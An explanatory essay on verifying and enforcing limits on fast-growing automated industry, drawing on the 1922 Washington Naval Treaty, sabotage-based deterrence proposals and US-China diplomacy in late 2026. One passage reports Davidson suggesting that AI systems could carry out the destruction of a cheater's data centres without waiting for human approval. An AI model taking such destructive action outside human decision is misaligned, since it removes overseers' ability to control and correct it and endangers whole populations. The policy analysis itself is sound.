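Suppose a treaty freezes industry at its present size, and inspectors notice cheating once a country's industry is 20 per cent over the limit. The table shows how long that industry would then take to reach twice the permitted size, and how large it would be if the other governments took six months to confirm the evidence and agree on a response.

| Doubling time | Time from detection to twice the limit | Size after six months of deliberation |
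|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 2.4 times the limit |
| 1 year | 9 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 18 months | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 3 years 8 months | 1.3 times |
| 30 years | 22 years | 1.2 times |

If industry doubled every year, inspectors would have enough warning only if governments had decided in advance how to respond. Satellites could give them more warning by spotting factories under construction. A factory that took six months to build would be visible six months before it added any output, and under a freeze any large new site would be evidence of cheating.

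A treaty that permitted fast growth would be harder to check, because there would be legal building sites everywhere. Under Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year, a country that increased production fivefold each year would be 25 per cent over the limit after one year and 56 per cent over after two. Plan A's zones would reduce how much inspectors had to measure, because a large automated factory outside a zone would break the rules whatever the country's total production.

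### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The best-known attempt to cap the output of heavy military industry concerned warships. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped the total weight of each navy.

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Largest number at full size | Aircraft carriers |
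|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 15 | 135,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 tons | 15 | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 9 | 81,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons | 5 | 60,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 5 | 60,000 tons |

The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, not counting fuel and reserve boiler water, and to guns no wider than 16 inches. The five countries scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building battleships for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship was hard to hide because it took about three years to build in a large shipyard.

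Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total and settled for 60. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted this because he thought Japan could not win a building race against American industry. A fixed ratio can therefore suit the country with the weaker industry, even if it looks humiliating.

Navies soon concentrated on ships that the treaty hardly limited. It let countries build as many cruisers as they wanted, provided each weighed no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. All five navies began to build cruisers of about that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930. The 1922 treaty had also let countries turn some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which proved more useful than battleships in the Second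 World War.

Some governments cheated by understating the weight of their ships, which foreign observers could count but not weigh. Japan announced that its Mogami-class cruisers would weigh 8,500 tons, but their designers had planned for about 9,500, and the finished ships were heavier still.

Japanese naval officers increasingly resented the ratio, and they gained influence at home after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty ended in 1936. The following year Japan began building the Yamato, which weighed nearly twice the old limit. It entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. Other countries had time to rearm, and American shipyards later outbuilt Japan's by a wide margin.

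The treaty held back battleships for about 14 years because they were large, slow to build and easy to count. For automated industry, this precedent favours limits on power stations, steelworks and chip factories over limits on robots. It is much less encouraging about timing, because an industry that doubled every year would quadruple during a two-year notice period and grow 128-fold in the seven years Japan needed to produce the Yamato.

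### Restraint by threat

Governments might also restrain one another without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that saw a rival about to gain dominant AI would sabotage the project by hacking it or, if necessary, attacking its data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by pursuing dominant AI. The three men suggest building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

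Plan A uses a similar threat to enforce its treaty. America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each side's chips also stop working unless the other regularly sends an encrypted message. If one country breaks the agreement, the other can destroy the violator's computing power without bombing its homeland.

Davidson's critique in Forethought explains why the plan needs this threat. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the plan, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. Davidson doubts that speed matters this much, because researchers would also know more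 about safety by then.

Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but in Plan A the same fear could stop a government from punishing a cheater, since it would lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise replace the data centres quickly. By then this would mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries, which Davidson thinks companies and voters would fiercely oppose.

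He suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the punishment without waiting for human approval. He leans towards starting with a different agreement, which would ban new chip factories and additional computing power but let AI improve slowly through better software. This ban would also restrain industry, because robots could not multiply for long without more chips.

Deterrence by sabotage would be harder to apply to factories than to data centres. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments can declare. The United States alone has more than 200,000 manufacturing sites, and automated factories could spread out further. If automated industry doubled every year, it could also rebuild quickly, taking one year to replace the loss of half its capacity and three years and four months to replace the loss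 of nine-tenths. To stop this growth, a rival would have to destroy half the industry every year.

The effect of an attack would depend heavily on its target. In 1943 Allied bombers attacked Germany's ball-bearing factories. German manufacturers dispersed production and used up their stocks, and the American bombing survey later found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. In 1944 the bombers attacked synthetic fuel plants, which were large and hard to replace, and the plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. An automated economy would have similar weak points in its chip factories and electricity grid, especially in its first years.

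An attack on another country's grid would be an act of war, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. In the fictional *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, American sabotage of Chinese AI leads to about a year of mutual attacks and then a war fought with drones and robots. China wins because its industry grows faster. A threat of sabotage may therefore be less likely to deter a rival that can rebuild quickly.

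### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have a dialogue on AI. The American think tank IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Earlier commitments were narrow. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In August 2025, the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue, but restricted both to non-military matters.

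None of this would limit factories. America's import ban on robots and China's export controls on drone parts suggest growing rivalry. Older arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in 2026, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese AI depends heavily on American advances, so slowing America would slow China too. This strategy would not work as well for robots, where China is ahead. An American limit on factories would probably leave Chinese factories growing as fast as before.

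In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of officials on each side would stay in constant contact and adjust the arrangements, even while the two countries spied on each other. Such constant adjustment would suit fast-growing industry better than ordinary treaty negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their nuclear missiles in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. If industrial output doubled every year, negotiators would need to settle the main limits before the growth began or within its first few years.
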